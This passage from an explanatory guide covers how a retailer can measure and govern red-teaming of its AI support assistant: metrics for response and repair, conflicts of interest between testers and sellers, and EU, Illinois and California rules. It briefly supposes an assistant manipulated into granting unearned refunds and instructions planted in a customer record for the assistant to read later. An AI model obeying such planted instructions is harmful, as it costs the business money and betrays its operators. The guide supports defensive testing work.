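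The report can still contain numbers. For example, "Two testers worked for 40 hours and found three ways to get an unearned refund, one of which worked in 7 of 10 reruns" gives a manager the effort, the findings and the reliability of one attack, without generalising to other attacks.

### Measuring the red team's own work

Managers who fund a red team also want to know whether it is worth the money. Counting its findings is a poor guide, because the count rises when testers work harder and when the product gets worse. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, an account of the company's conventional security team, rejects counts of operations and vulnerabilities for a similar reason. Adobe measures how quickly its defenders respond to a simulated break-in:

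- Time to detection runs from the red team's action to a usable alert.
- Time to containment runs from the alert until the attackers can do nothing more.
- Time to eviction ends when defenders have removed every foothold the attackers left behind.

Adobe also rates the difficulty of each stage of an attack from 1 to 5, because catching a crude intrusion in an hour is easier than catching a sophisticated one as quickly.

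The first two times apply well to the retailer. If a fraudster's program wins a $150 refund every ten minutes, the retailer loses $1,800 if it stops the program after two hours and $43,200 if it takes two days. Eviction matters less for a chat window, but it would apply if an attacker had planted instructions in a customer record that the assistant reads later.

Adobe's account doesn't cover repairs, so the retailer should add two measures of its own, time to repair and recurrence. Time to repair runs from the report of a fault to a retest that confirms the fix. The retailer should report open faults alongside the average, because the average covers only closed ones. If engineers fix six faults in five days each and leave four open for three months, the average is still five days. Recurrence is the share of repaired faults that later reappear. Testers should check for it with new wordings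 as well as the original one, because a team that blocks exact phrases can close faults quickly but will have a high recurrence rate.

### Who finds the faults and who sells the fixes

Many companies that test AI systems also sell protection for them, so an alarming report helps their sales. A supplier that tests its own model benefits from a reassuring one. Neither interest makes a result wrong, and companies such as Cisco have published useful data. But the retailer shouldn't rely solely on a filter's seller to measure whether it needs the filter or whether the filter works.

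An organisation can hire one firm to find faults and another to fix them. If it buys fixes from the firm that tested it, someone else should run the before-and-after comparison, using both attacks the seller hasn't seen and legitimate requests. A fixed fee is safer than payment per finding, which rewards splitting one fault into several. Microsoft separates the roles internally: its red team identifies risks and its product teams develop the fixes. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, argues that better methods can't remove conflicts of interest and that independent evaluators should also assess whether a test could support the claim based on it.

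### What the law requires

Few organisations have a legal duty to red team. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, and *Recital 114* allows the testers to be internal or independent and external. The duty falls on developers of the most capable models, so a retailer that only uses one in a support assistant wouldn't normally have it.

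Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as going further than those in California and New York because of this requirement. It covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor each year to check their compliance. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

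Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the results. The audit covers compliance and internal controls, so the auditor does not have to attack the model.

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a register of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that state law requires for AI systems. They may not audit their own work, and their reports must describe what they didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence.

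AI audits remain voluntary for most businesses. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. None of these provisions sets a maximum attack success rate, so a retailer that commissions an audit would have to supply its own limit. Its written release rule would be a good starting point.
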